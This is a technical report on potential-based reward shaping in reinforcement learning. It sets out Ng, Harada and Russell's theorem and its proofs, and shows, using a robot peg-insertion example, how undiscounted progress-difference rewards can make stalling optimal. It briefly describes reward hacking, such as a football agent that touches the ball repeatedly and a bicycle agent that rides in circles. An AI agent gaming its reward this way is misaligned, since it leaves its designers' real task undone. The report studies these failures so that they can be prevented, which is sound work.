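# Potential-based reward shaping and the stagnation problem with progress rewards

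## Rewards, discounting and estimates of progress

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as the program controlling a robot arm, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The outcome reward defines the task and is usually 1 on completion and 0 otherwise. Success can be so rare that the agent learns nothing from this reward. Reward shaping is meant to speed up learning by adding a second reward, the shaping reward, on the way to the goal. In robotics, the shaping reward now often comes from a progress model, a neural network that estimates from camera images how far the task has advanced.

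Extra reward can also change which behaviour is best. Potential-based shaping adds a reward equal to the discounted change in a score assigned to each state, and a 1999 theorem guarantees that this leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged. Rewarding the undiscounted increase in estimated progress has no such guarantee, and it can make stagnation optimal, where the agent reaches a nearly finished state and stays there. The two formulas differ only in the discount factor, typically 0.99, and explaining why it matters requires some terminology.

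### The decision problem

The standard model is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the agent is in a state s and chooses an action a. The environment then moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward r. That probability depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. A single camera image often lacks some of this information. A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each state. An episode is one run of the task. It ends when the agent enters a terminal state, where it stays and receives no further reward.

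What the agent learns to maximise is the return, the sum of all rewards from time t onward, with each one shrunk for every step of delay:

G_t = r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 to one that needs 17. Discounting therefore gives the agent a weak but constant incentive to finish sooner. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, 2024) repeats a common rule of thumb that the agent's effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ) steps. For γ = 0.99 this is 100 steps, or ten seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second. The rule is loose, since a reward 100 steps away still keeps 37% of its worth. The same fraction also gives the exact return from a reward of 1 at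 every step for ever, which is 100 in this case.

The value function V^π(s) is the expected return from state s under policy π. The Q-function Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the agent takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in any state, and its Q-function, Q*, satisfies Bellman's equation:

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

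R(s, a) is the expected immediate reward, and E averages over the possible next states. An agent with Q* needs no further planning, because the action with the highest Q-value in each state is optimal. Only the order of the actions within a state matters, so a shaping reward can change every Q-value without harm as long as the best action in each state remains the best.

The discount factor γ makes a difference even in a trivial task. Murphy uses a corridor of five cells with a terminal cell at each end and a reward of 1 for entering the bottom one. With γ = 0.9, moving down is worth 1 from the cell beside the goal, 0.9 from the middle cell and 0.81 from the cell above that. With γ = 1, the Q-function no longer favours the direct route from the middle cell. Both moves are worth 1, because an agent that first goes up can still turn round and reach the goal.

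### Why outcome rewards are hard to learn from

Outcome rewards are easy to write down but hard to learn from. For a peg that has to go into a hole, the designer only needs a test for insertion. But as Roy explains, the agent explores without any feedback until it happens to find the solution, and only then has something to reinforce. Suppose an untrained policy gets the peg in once in a thousand attempts. The other 999 episodes all have a return of zero, whether the arm brought the peg to the rim of the hole or moved it around on the far side of the table, so the returns give the learning algorithm no way to rank them. Longer tasks are harder to learn, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with their length.

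Even when a run succeeds, it is unclear which of several hundred actions deserves the credit. *ARS* (2026), which presents a system for scoring recorded robot attempts, observes that successful runs can contain failed attempts and that failed runs can contain useful steps. A single 1 or 0 at the end scores every step in a run the same way. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey of the field, that a terminal signal does not distinguish actions that advance the task from those that change nothing or undo earlier work.

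How bad this is in practice depends on the task. In *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a robot had to fit a block with four holes onto four pegs, four times in a row. It did not learn in a pilot run with reward only at the very end, but the paper gives no figures for that run, so this is weak evidence. With a reward after each insertion, the robot completed 48 of 80 insertions after 300 training episodes. On three simulated tasks in the same paper, however, rewarding only success brought the average success rate to 85.8% after 1,000 rounds of training. Those policies started from a large pretrained model and probably succeeded occasionally from the start, which is all that learning from an outcome reward requires.

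The older remedy is a dense reward that an engineer writes by hand, such as one for reducing the distance between peg and hole. Each task needs its own reward, which often depends on exact object positions that are available in a simulator but not from a camera. Hand-written rewards also make reward hacking more likely, where an agent earns high reward under the rule without achieving what the designer wanted. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent is rewarded each time it touches the ball, and learns to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win.

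### What a progress model takes in and puts out

A progress model replaces the engineer's formula with a learned estimate. It needs evidence about the current situation and a description of the goal. The simplest models use one image as evidence, which is fast to process but ambiguous, since two nearly identical images can belong to different stages of a task. Others use the sequence of images so far, or a pair of images from before and after an action. In simulation, a model can also read object positions directly. The goal is usually described in a sentence. Some models instead take a picture of the finished state or a whole demonstration. Either one specifies physical details that a sentence leaves open, but somebody has to supply it.

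The survey by Zhang and colleagues finds more variety in the outputs. The most common is a score for each state. The model in *ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) takes an instruction and the video frames up to the present, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. In training, frame t of a successful demonstration with T frames gets the label t/T. Successful demonstrations contain no failures, so training also uses clips played partly in reverse. In such a clip, an arm that has just grasped a cup appears to drop it, and the labels fall.

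A model can instead output the change between two states. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes two images and a task description and outputs a signed number, which is positive if the second image is further along in the task. Its labels measure the change as a share of the task remaining at the first image. In a demonstration of 100 frames, going from frame 20 to frame 60 covers 40 of the remaining 80 frames, so the label is 0.5. If the two images' pixels differ by less than about 1%, the label is 0.

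Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, use a related quantity that they call a hop. A move from 0.6 to 0.9 covers three quarters of the remaining distance, so it is a hop of 0.75. A move from 0.9 back to 0.6 loses a third of the progress already made, so it is a hop of −0.33. They use hops because errors accumulate when one adds many predicted differences, and the total can leave the range from 0 to 1, whereas a score rebuilt from hops stays within it. They average three scores rebuilt this way, one starting from the initial state, one from the goal and one from the previous step.

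Then there are rankings, where the model only picks the more advanced of two states or two video clips. Such comparisons are easier to get right than numbers, but a ranking is not yet a reward, and a further model has to turn many comparisons into a single score. (A few systems output program code that computes a reward from the state, which works where the relevant variables are available, mostly in simulators.)

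All of these depend on an estimate of how much progress a given moment represents, and elapsed time is a crude one. *Grana* (2026), which describes a model that estimates progress within each unfinished subtask, warns that elapsed time misrepresents progress when subtasks vary in relative length or when a failure undoes earlier work. If an operator spends 50 of 100 frames lining up a peg, time-based labels count alignment as half the task, but a quicker operator would have produced a different figure for the same physical act. Tan and colleagues reduce this problem by having people mark the boundaries between subtasks and then giving every subtask an equal share of the total, however long it took. The resulting labels are more stable but almost as arbitrary, so a score of 0.9 should not be read as a measurement that a tenth of the work is left.

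### A peg, a hole and three ways to pay

The rest of this report uses the example of a robot arm that has to insert a peg into a hole. Φ(s) is the progress score of state s, known as a potential in the theory of shaping. It is 0 at the start, 0.9 when the peg rests at the mouth of the hole, and 1 when the peg is in. The discount factor is 0.99. Insertion gives an outcome reward of 1 and ends the episode.

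In the *ReWiND* experiments, a human supervisor decides whether the task has succeeded. Tan and colleagues automate this decision by counting the task as complete once the progress score reaches 0.95, so a peg resting at the hole, with a score of 0.9, would fall just short.

Given Φ, there are at least three ways to turn it into a payment for a step from state s to state s′:

- The progress-level reward is the score itself, Φ(s′), at every step. Zhang and colleagues use this in *ReWiND*, with a bonus on success.
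- The progress-difference reward is the undiscounted change, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The output of the model by Zhai and colleagues plays the same part, although it measures change relative to what remains, and so its successive values do not add up to Φ.
- The potential-based reward is γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). Tan and colleagues add this to the outcome reward, and Xu and colleagues do the same.

The table gives the payment for a single step under each rule, leaving out the outcome reward.

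| Step | Progress-level | Progress-difference | Potential-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancing from 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.094 |
| Standing still at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | −0.009 |
| Slipping from 0.9 to 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.405 |

The progress-level reward differs from the other two because it depends only on the peg's current position, not its previous one, so even the slip earns 0.5. The values in the other two columns are nearly equal and would be hard to tell apart on a plot of one episode.

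The two rewards differ when the robot stands still. If it holds the peg at the mouth of the hole, the progress-difference reward is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, while the potential-based reward is 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.9 = −0.009. In general, the potential-based rule penalizes standing still by (1 − γ)Φ(s) per step, so the penalty grows with the progress already made, from 0 at the start to 0.005 at the halfway mark and 0.009 at the hole. To avoid a negative reward at the hole, the robot would have to raise its score from 0.9 to about 0.909 in a single step.

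## The proof that discounted potential differences preserve optimal policies

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle while steering it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it collected reward while riding towards the goal and lost none while riding away.

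*Reinforcement Learning: An Introduction*, the standard textbook by Sutton and Barto, advises against using the reward to tell an agent how to reach its goal, because the agent may find a way to collect the reward for subgoals without reaching the real goal (quoted in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, 2025). The 1999 theorem shows that this advice is stricter than it needs to be. A designer can add any amount of guidance to the reward, as long as the added reward is a discounted difference in potential between successive states.

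### A loop that pays

Klassen's (2016) slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, simplify the bicycle example to four positions in a row, with the goal beyond the fourth. Each move between neighbouring positions gives a reward of −1, and the move from position 4 into the goal gives 100. Rewards are not discounted, so the direct route from position 1 has a return of −3 + 100 = 97.

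If every move to the right between positions earns an added bonus of 3, the direct route returns 106. But a move to the right followed by a move to the left now earns 2 − 1 = 1, and the agent can repeat the pair any number of times before going to the goal. A hundred repetitions bring the total to 206. No policy is optimal, because one more repetition always adds 1.

Klassen fixes this by assigning the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, assigning the goal 9 as well, and adding the change in potential to the reward for each move. A move to the right still gives −1 + 3 = 2, but a move to the left now gives −1 − 3 = −4. The loop therefore loses 2, as it did before the bonus was added. The direct route still returns 106, which is 9 more than without shaping. Every other route to the goal also gains 9, because the rises and falls in potential along the way cancel.

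Discounting can hide the fault in the simple bonus. With γ = 0.99, a two-step detour from position 4 earns about 1 but delays the final reward of 100 by two steps, which reduces its discounted value by about 2, so the agent should go straight to the goal. With γ = 0.999, the delay reduces that value by only 0.2, so the agent does better by looping. The outcome depends on the bonus, the final reward and the discount factor. Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) note that a designer could try to balance the magnitudes of such rewards, but that this is tricky in practice.

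### What the theorem states

In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) asked which shaping rewards need no such balancing. Let M be a Markov decision process with finitely many states and an outcome reward R. Let M′ be the same process with the reward R + F, where the shaping reward F(s, a, s′) may depend on the state, the action and the next state. F is potential-based if it equals γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) on every transition, for some function Φ of the state alone.

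The theorem has two halves, sufficiency and necessity. Sufficiency means that if F is potential-based, M and M′ have the same optimal policies for any transition probabilities and any outcome reward. Necessity means that if F is not potential-based, M and M′ have no optimal policy in common for at least one choice of transition probabilities and outcome reward. *Robusta* (2021), a paper on selecting features for machine learning, restates both halves in nearly this form.

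The theorem does not require Φ to be accurate, so a table of random numbers would satisfy it as well as a good progress model would. The discount factor in the formula has to match the one the agent uses to compute its return, or the terms in the proof no longer cancel. The case γ = 1 needs extra conditions, including that every policy eventually reaches an end state, so we assume γ < 1 from here on.

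### First proof: adding up the shaping rewards

The shorter proof follows one trajectory through states s_0, s_1, s_2 and so on, and adds up the discounted shaping rewards:

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + γ²[γΦ(s_3) − Φ(s_2)] + …

The term γΦ(s_1) appears with a plus sign in the first bracket and with a minus sign in the second. The term γ²Φ(s_2) cancels in the same way between the second and third brackets, and so on down the line. After T steps, all that remains is

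γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

As T grows, γ^T Φ(s_T) goes to zero if Φ is bounded. A progress score between 0 and 1 is bounded, and with γ = 0.99 the term is below 0.00005 after a thousand steps. An episode that ends sooner leaves a remainder, which designers usually remove by setting the terminal potential to zero. The shaped return is therefore the original return minus Φ(s_0). The agent does not choose its starting state, so shaping changes the return of every trajectory available to it by the same amount.

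Suppose the robot starts with the peg at a score of 0.5 and never inserts it. If it stays where it is, it receives −0.005 at every step, for a discounted total of −0.5 over an endless episode. If it moves the peg to the mouth of the hole in one step and stays there, it first receives 0.99 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.391. After that it receives −0.009 at every step, which adds up to −0.891 when discounted to the start. These penalties cancel the earlier gain and bring the total to −0.5, the same as if the robot had never moved the peg.

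Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, compare potential-based shaping to a conservative force field such as gravity. The energy needed to carry a weight up a hill depends on the heights at the two ends, not on the path. With discounting, the total shaping reward also depends on the number of steps, but over an endless trajectory it depends only on the starting state.

### Second proof: subtracting the potential from Bellman's equation

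The other proof works with Q-values, and it gives an exact formula for how shaping changes them. It starts from Bellman's equation for the original process, with the reward written inside the average over next states:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

Subtract Φ(s) from both sides. On the right, also add γΦ(s′) and take it away again. The part taken away can go inside the maximum, because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′:

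Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max over a′ of (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ]

The two middle terms are the shaping reward F. If Q̂(s, a) stands for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), the equation becomes

Q̂(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + F(s, a, s′) + γ max over a′ of Q̂(s′, a′) ]

This is Bellman's equation for the shaped process. With γ below 1 it has only one solution, so Q̂ must be the optimal Q-function of M′:

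shaped Q*(s, a) = original Q*(s, a) − Φ(s)

The potential depends on the state and not on the action, so shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action in a given state, and the best action remains the best.

When the peg is at the mouth of the hole, where Φ is 0.9, the robot has three options: push the peg in, hold still for a step, or withdraw to a position where Φ is 0.5, from which it can return in one step. The potential is zero once the episode ends.

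| Action | Original Q-value | Immediate reward with shaping | Shaped Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the peg in | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hold still | 0.99 | −0.009 | 0.09 |
| Withdraw | 0.9801 | −0.405 | 0.0801 |

Every shaped Q-value is 0.9 below the original, so the difference in Q-value between withdrawing and holding still remains just 0.0099. Withdrawing has a far lower immediate reward, but the robot recovers most of the 0.405 it loses when it returns to the hole.

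### The ranking of all policies

Neither proof depends on the policy being a good one. The sum along a trajectory cancels however the agent chooses its actions, and the Bellman argument works just as well for a fixed policy π, without the maximum. Klassen therefore gives the more general result

shaped V^π(s) = original V^π(s) − Φ(s)

for every policy π. If one policy beats another by 0.05 from some starting state, it beats it by 0.05 after shaping. Where episodes begin in different states, every policy loses the average potential of those states, and the ranking is again the same.

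This matters because training rarely reaches an optimal policy. A policy whose return is within 0.01 of the best in the shaped task is also within 0.01 of the best in the original task. If the theorem preserved only the optimal policies, an agent could come that close to the best shaped return and still do very badly at the original task. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which takes its potential from a model that interprets images, relies on this stronger guarantee and notes that the ordering of policies does not depend on whether the potential is correct.

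Parr points out that a bad potential can still slow learning and waste exploration on useless parts of the task. The theorem limits the harm to lost time but doesn't bound how much time is lost.

### Why no other form is safe in every task

The necessity half needs only three states. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, extend the theorem to games with several players and adapt the original construction. For a single agent it works as follows. From state A, one action leads straight to state C, where the episode ends. Another leads to state B, and from there the agent can only go on to C. The difference in shaping reward between the detour and the direct route is

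Δ = F(A, B) + γF(B, C) − F(A, C)

If F is potential-based and its potential is zero at C, both routes give a shaping return of −Φ(A), so Δ is zero. If Δ were zero for every choice of A and B, −F(s, C) would be a potential for F. So if F is not potential-based, Δ must be nonzero for some pair of states A and B.

Suppose the outcome reward is Δ/2 for the direct move and zero everywhere else. If Δ is positive, the direct route is better by Δ/2 without shaping. With shaping, the detour earns Δ more in shaping reward and is better by Δ/2. If Δ is negative, the direct move carries a penalty, but shaping makes the direct route better.

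For example, let the shaping reward be 0.3 for the direct move and 0.2 for each of the two moves of the detour, with γ = 0.99. The detour then earns 0.2 + 0.198 = 0.398 in shaping reward, which exceeds the direct move's 0.3 by Δ = 0.098, and the direct move gets an outcome reward of half that, 0.049. The direct route has the higher return in the original task (0.049 against 0), but the detour has the higher return in the shaped task (0.398 against 0.349).

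The construction chooses the transitions and the outcome reward after F is known, to do as much harm as possible. Ng and colleagues therefore qualify the necessity claim, saying that other forms may lead to worse policies unless one assumes more about the decision process. The theorem shows that no other form is safe for all possible transitions. The bonus of 3 in the bicycle example is not potential-based, yet with γ = 0.99 it leaves the direct route optimal. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against reading the theorem to mean that all useful shaping must be potential-based.

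The original result assumes that the designer knows nothing about the transitions, so any state might follow any other. A designer may know more, for example that a robot cannot move a peg across the table in a single step, or that an agent in a grid can only move to neighbouring cells. Jenner and colleagues prove that potential-based shaping is still the only safe form when the designer knows that certain transitions are impossible, provided that whenever two next states are possible from the same state, different actions could lead to them. Their result still requires the shaping to be safe for every outcome reward. A designer who knows the outcome reward, as robot engineers usually do, has more safe options than either theorem allows for.

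The necessity half applies directly to the progress-difference reward, which, according to Parr, practitioners sometimes use in place of the discounted form. No other potential Ψ can produce the same rewards and so restore the guarantee. When a robot stands still in state s, the progress-difference reward is zero, while Ψ would give γΨ(s) − Ψ(s), which is zero only if Ψ(s) is zero. Since this holds in every state, Ψ would have to be zero everywhere and could never reward progress.

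### Loops can still earn shaping reward

A popular summary of the theorem, that going round in a loop earns no shaping reward, is correct without discounting. Parr introduces the idea with this case, where the shaping rewards around any loop must add up to zero. Bahrpeyma corrects the summary for the discounted case, noting that single steps around a loop can earn a positive reward and that the theorem fixes the discounted total over the whole trajectory.

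If the robot moves the peg from 0.5 to 0.9 and back, it earns 0.391 on the way up and −0.405 on the way down. Discounted to the start of the loop, the sum is about −0.01. In general, a loop of n steps that begins and ends in state s earns

(γⁿ − 1)Φ(s)

This is a small loss when the potential is positive and a gain when it is negative. Negative potentials are common because minus the distance to the goal is an obvious choice. At a distance of 10, with Φ = −10, an agent receives 0.199 from every two-step loop and 0.1 from every step on which it does nothing.

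The agent gains no advantage from this. If it stays at that distance forever, its shaping rewards add up to 10. If it goes to the goal, where the potential is zero, they also add up to 10, and it receives the outcome reward as well. Any other route gives the same 10, so looping never earns more shaping reward than other behavior, which would have removed the bicycle's incentive to circle. Positive shaping rewards in the log of a robot moving back and forth therefore don't violate the theorem.

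### The ideal potential

Since every potential is safe, the choice among them affects only how fast the agent learns. The best candidate is the optimal value function V*, which gives the highest expected return obtainable from each state. Ng and colleagues suggested it, and the formula for the shift in Q-values shows why. With Φ = V*,

shaped Q*(s, a) = original Q*(s, a) − V*(s)

This is zero for the best action in each state and negative for every other action. The best shaped return from any state is therefore zero, and the term for future rewards drops out of Bellman's equation. What remains is the immediate reward:

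shaped Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γV*(s′) − V*(s) ]

Lu and colleagues show that the agent then needs to look only one step ahead to find the best action. At the mouth of the hole, pushing the peg in would earn 0, holding still −0.01 and withdrawing −0.0199, and these immediate rewards equal the full Q-values. Parr makes the same point about value iteration, which computes V* by repeatedly applying Bellman's equation to an initial guess. With this potential and an initial guess of zero, value iteration finishes after one pass.

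A progress score differs from V*. Suppose the peg has jammed at the mouth of the hole, with a score of 0.9, and the robot has to withdraw to 0.5 before it can try again. The progress potential gives −0.405 for this correct move and only −0.009 for holding still. Withdrawing is still optimal, but the robot has to learn this from later rewards. If the potential were V*, it would already be higher for the withdrawn position than for the jammed one, and the correct move would not be penalized.

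V* and the progress model's estimate also differ when nothing goes wrong. In a task that takes 100 steps, with γ = 0.99 and a reward of 1 on the last step, V* is 0.37 at the start and 0.61 halfway through. A progress model trained on elapsed time would give 0 and 0.5, but these errors do not change the optimal policy.

Using V* as the potential requires already knowing the solution to the problem. *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) calls this circular and instead builds the potential from the agent's own value estimates as it learns. Other designers approximate V* from their knowledge of the task, as Ng and colleagues did in their grid-world experiments by using the distance to the goal.

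Wiewiora showed in 2003 that potential-based shaping can be equivalent to changing a learner's initial Q-values. Bahrpeyma describes the result using two learners that each keep a table of Q-values. One starts with zeros and receives the shaping reward. The other starts with every Q-value set to Φ(s) and receives no shaping reward. After the same experience, their tables differ by Φ(s) in every state, as the theorem's formula would suggest. If both usually pick the action with the highest value and sometimes a random one, they behave identically. For these learners, a good approximation therefore provides a better first guess. The equivalence does not automatically carry over to neural networks, where changing the value of one state also changes the values of others.

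## When rewarding the rise in progress makes stalling optimal

The progress-difference reward, Φ(next state) − Φ(current state), is not potential-based for any γ below 1, so it is not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. But the theorem implies only that such a reward does harm in some task, so an engineer working on peg insertion still needs to check whether it does harm there.

Engineers use this reward, and some attribute a guarantee to it that it doesn't have. *Learning to Present* (2026) describes an agent that makes slides and earns the undiscounted change in slide quality after each action, together with a separate reward for the action itself. The paper claims that shaping of this class preserves the optimal policy. *Fiatlux* (Bushuyeu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which a simulated humanoid robot climbs a ladder to change a light bulb, also rewards the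 undiscounted change and calls it potential-based shaping. This label would be correct with γ = 1, but most agents learn with a discount factor below 1.

### What the agent is maximising

Tan and colleagues derive the return that this reward produces. Over an episode that passes through states s_0 to s_T, it is

G = [Φ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[Φ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … + γ^(T−1)[Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_(T−1))]

Every score between the first and the last appears twice. Φ(s_t) has a plus sign in the reward for entering state s_t, with weight γ^(t−1), and a minus sign in the reward for leaving it, one step later, with weight γ^t. The discounted potential-based reward gives both the same weight, so they cancel. Here a remainder of γ^(t−1) − γ^t, or (1 − γ)γ^(t−1), survives. Collecting the terms gives

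G = −Φ(s_0) + (1 − γ) Σ γ^(t−1) Φ(s_t) + γ^(T−1) Φ(s_T)

where the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1.

The weights on the scores after s_0 add up to 1, so the return is a weighted average of all later progress scores, minus the score at the start. Earlier states get more weight than later ones, and the last state gets all the remaining weight, as if the agent stayed there forever.

Without discounting, the intermediate scores would drop out and the total would be Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0), so a robot that dropped the peg and picked it up again would lose nothing. With discounting, every step at a low score pulls the average down and every step at a high score pulls it up. The same thing is visible in a single step:

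Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)] + (1 − γ)Φ(s′)

The bracketed term is the potential-based reward, which does not affect the optimal policy. The remaining term is a small reward for the current level of progress, equal to 1% of the current score when γ = 0.99. At the mouth of the hole, this reward is 0.009 per step, which exactly offsets the potential-based penalty for standing still.

### Certain completion still beats stalling

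Tan and colleagues then let T go to infinity, which makes the last term of the formula vanish. They conclude that the agent will quickly reach a high-progress state and stay there instead of completing the task, which they call the semantic trap. The algebra is correct, but the conclusion needs further conditions.

If the episode continues after the peg is in, a robot that stays in the finished state, with a score of 1, has a higher average than one that stays at 0.9. If insertion ends the episode, T is finite and the last term does not vanish. From the mouth of the hole, holding the peg there forever gives −0.9 + 0.9 = 0, and inserting it in one step gives −0.9 + 1 = 0.1. Without the last term, insertion would appear to be worth −0.9, the worst result available. That figure would be right only if the designer gave the finished state a score of zero and still rewarded undiscounted differences.

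Slowness alone doesn't make stalling better either. If insertion takes 100 steps and the score stays at 0.9 until the end, inserting is still worth 0.037, while holding is worth 0. But engineers often add a small penalty for moving to keep a robot's motion smooth. A penalty of 0.001 per step would subtract 0.063 over those 100 steps and make holding the better choice.

Without such penalties, the averaging formula shows when stalling is optimal. A robot that stalls at 0.9 has an average score of 0.9. Going on to finish can lower that average only if some later scores fall below 0.9, or leave it unchanged if the finished state scores no higher. Scores can fall if an attempt fails or if the only way to finish leads through states with less progress. The thresholds below are calculated from the formula for the peg example, not measured on a robot.

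### Risky attempts

Tan and colleagues write in their main text that the agent prefers a safe state to "potentially risky trajectories", but their proof leaves out this risk, and the risk makes a large difference. Suppose each attempt to insert the peg takes one step and succeeds with probability p. If an attempt fails, the peg falls on the table and the score drops to 0. The robot has to retrieve the peg, and the score returns to 0.9 in a single jump 20 steps after the failed attempt.

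Success earns 0.1. Failure costs 0.9 at once, and the robot later earns the same 0.9 back, but by then discounting has reduced it to 0.9 × 0.99²⁰ = 0.736. The net loss is 0.164. Trying is better than holding still only if

0.1p > 0.164(1 − p)

which requires a success chance above about 0.62.

A robot with an even chance of success on each attempt would need two attempts on average, so insertion is an easy task by most standards. But trying until the peg goes in has a return of about −0.05, compared with 0 for never trying. Stalling is therefore the optimal policy for this reward, and a better learning algorithm would just learn to stall more reliably.

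The threshold depends on what a failure costs and what success adds.

| Discount factor | After a failure | Outcome reward | Success chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Score returns in one jump after 20 steps | None | 0.62 |
| 0.99 | Score climbs back evenly over 20 steps | None | 0.47 |
| 0.999 | Score returns in one jump after 20 steps | None | 0.15 |
| 0.99 | Score returns in one jump after 20 steps | 1 | 0.13 |
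| 0.99 | Score stays at 0 for ever | None | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | Score stays at 0 for ever | 1 | 0.45 |

Raising γ to 0.999 helps because the loss comes from discounting the 0.9 that the robot earns back. If the peg breaks, the robot earns nothing back and the threshold is 0.9 for every γ below 1. *Bridging the Gap between Total and Discounted Return Maximization in Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Wen and colleagues, 2024) gives a more general reason not to rely on γ. In its three-state example, the policy with the highest discounted return loops forever and has the lowest undiscounted total, however close γ is to 1.

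An outcome reward of 1 works better, at least when success is one step away. It lowers the threshold from 0.62 to 0.13, and an outcome reward of 10 would lower it to 0.016. No finite outcome reward lowers it to zero, so stalling is still optimal when the chance of success is low enough.

These thresholds refer to the best success chance the robot could achieve with practice, and early in training its chance is lower. If it could eventually insert the peg nine times in ten but now manages one in ten, its attempts will lose reward on average, even with the outcome reward added, and it may stop trying before it improves. This stalling is a failure of learning, since the optimal policy still finishes the task, but an observer who only sees the robot holding the peg at the hole cannot distinguish it from optimal stalling.

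### Detours

Finishing a task can also reduce a robot's total reward when the outcome of every action is certain. In the jammed peg example, the robot has to withdraw the peg to a position with a score of 0.5, realign it, and push it in with one movement. The robot loses 0.4 immediately by withdrawing the peg and gains 0.5 from the final movement n steps later. It gains overall only if the discounted reward for that movement, 0.5 × 0.99ⁿ, exceeds 0.4, so n can be at most 22. At ten actions a second, a robot that needs 2.3 seconds to realign the peg gets more reward by leaving it jammed.

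The limit rises to 223 steps with γ = 0.999, and to 131 steps with γ = 0.99 and an outcome reward of 1. In both cases, a long enough correction is still not worth making.

Video games contain much longer detours. *Gotta Learn Fast* (Nichol, Pfau and colleagues, 2018) introduced a benchmark built from the *Sonic the Hedgehog* games, in which the player mostly runs to the right. The reward at each step is proportional to the change in horizontal position, so running left gives a negative reward. In one level, the player has to run left for a long stretch before the route turns right again. An average player takes 20 to 30 seconds to make up the lost ground, which is 300 to 450 steps at the benchmark's rate of about 15 steps a second. One of the learning algorithms tested used γ = 0.99. When the player has to turn back, this discount reduces the new progress beyond the detour to between 1% and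 5% of its undiscounted value.

The benchmark also pays a bonus for completing a level, but Nichol and colleagues note that discounting may keep agents from using it. A bonus 500 steps away retains 0.7% of its value, and an episode can last 4,500 steps. The outcome reward that helped so much in the peg task would therefore have very little effect here.

They changed the rule for their own agents and rewarded only increases in the furthest position reached in the episode, so running left carried no penalty. They report a sizable gain in performance. The gain does not prove that turning back had been suboptimal under the old reward, because removing the penalty also removes a deterrent to exploring to the left. They add that the new reward still gives the agent no information about when to turn back.

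### Unfinished states with a full score

So far the peg at the mouth of the hole has had a score of 0.9 and the inserted peg a score of 1. A learned progress model may not separate them so well. If it also gives the resting peg a score of 1, insertion adds no reward, so holding still is as good as finishing and strictly better than an attempt that might fail. Lowering the resting peg's score to 0.99 helps little, because with the same 20-step recovery as before, the robot would need a success chance of about 0.95 to make an attempt worthwhile.

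Errors like this are likely in the tasks where they matter most. Zhang and colleagues consider current progress models too coarse because many use sparsely sampled frames or broad task stages and can miss precise alignment, slight object movements or an unstable grasp. When a robot inserts a peg into a hole, precise alignment may be the only difference between a nearly finished state and a finished one. Zhang and colleagues also point out that careful alignment can produce a long plateau in the score, which a model has to distinguish from a lack of progress. The progress-difference reward is zero in both cases.

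Some general-purpose models also indicate success too early. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compared several vision-language models, which interpret images and text together, on a robot's search for a laptop that was out of sight. Qwen tended to indicate completion early, mostly because it misidentified something else as the laptop. A robot rewarded for increases in Qwen's score would collect nearly all of its reward before finding the laptop, so it would gain little by continuing to search.

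An outcome reward from a separate, reliable test of success breaks the tie, because finishing then earns 1 even if the progress score does not change. It cannot break the tie if the same faulty score also decides when the task is complete.

### The same gamble with the discount restored

Potential-based shaping removes all of these thresholds. In the risky insertion example, with an outcome reward of 1 and a terminal potential of zero, shaping lowers every return from the mouth of the hole by 0.9. Holding the peg there forever is therefore worth −0.9, while inserting it is worth 0.1.

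If an attempt fails and the robot then recovers the peg and holds it at the hole for ever, it earns no outcome reward, so this too is worth −0.9. An attempt is therefore worth

0.1p − 0.9(1 − p) = −0.9 + p

against −0.9 for holding still. Any chance of success is worth taking. The detour works out the same way. Withdrawing the jammed peg and inserting it n steps later has a return of −0.9 + 0.99ⁿ, which is better than −0.9 for every n. Scoring the resting peg at 1 would change holding still to −1 and insertion to 0, leaving the difference between them at 1.

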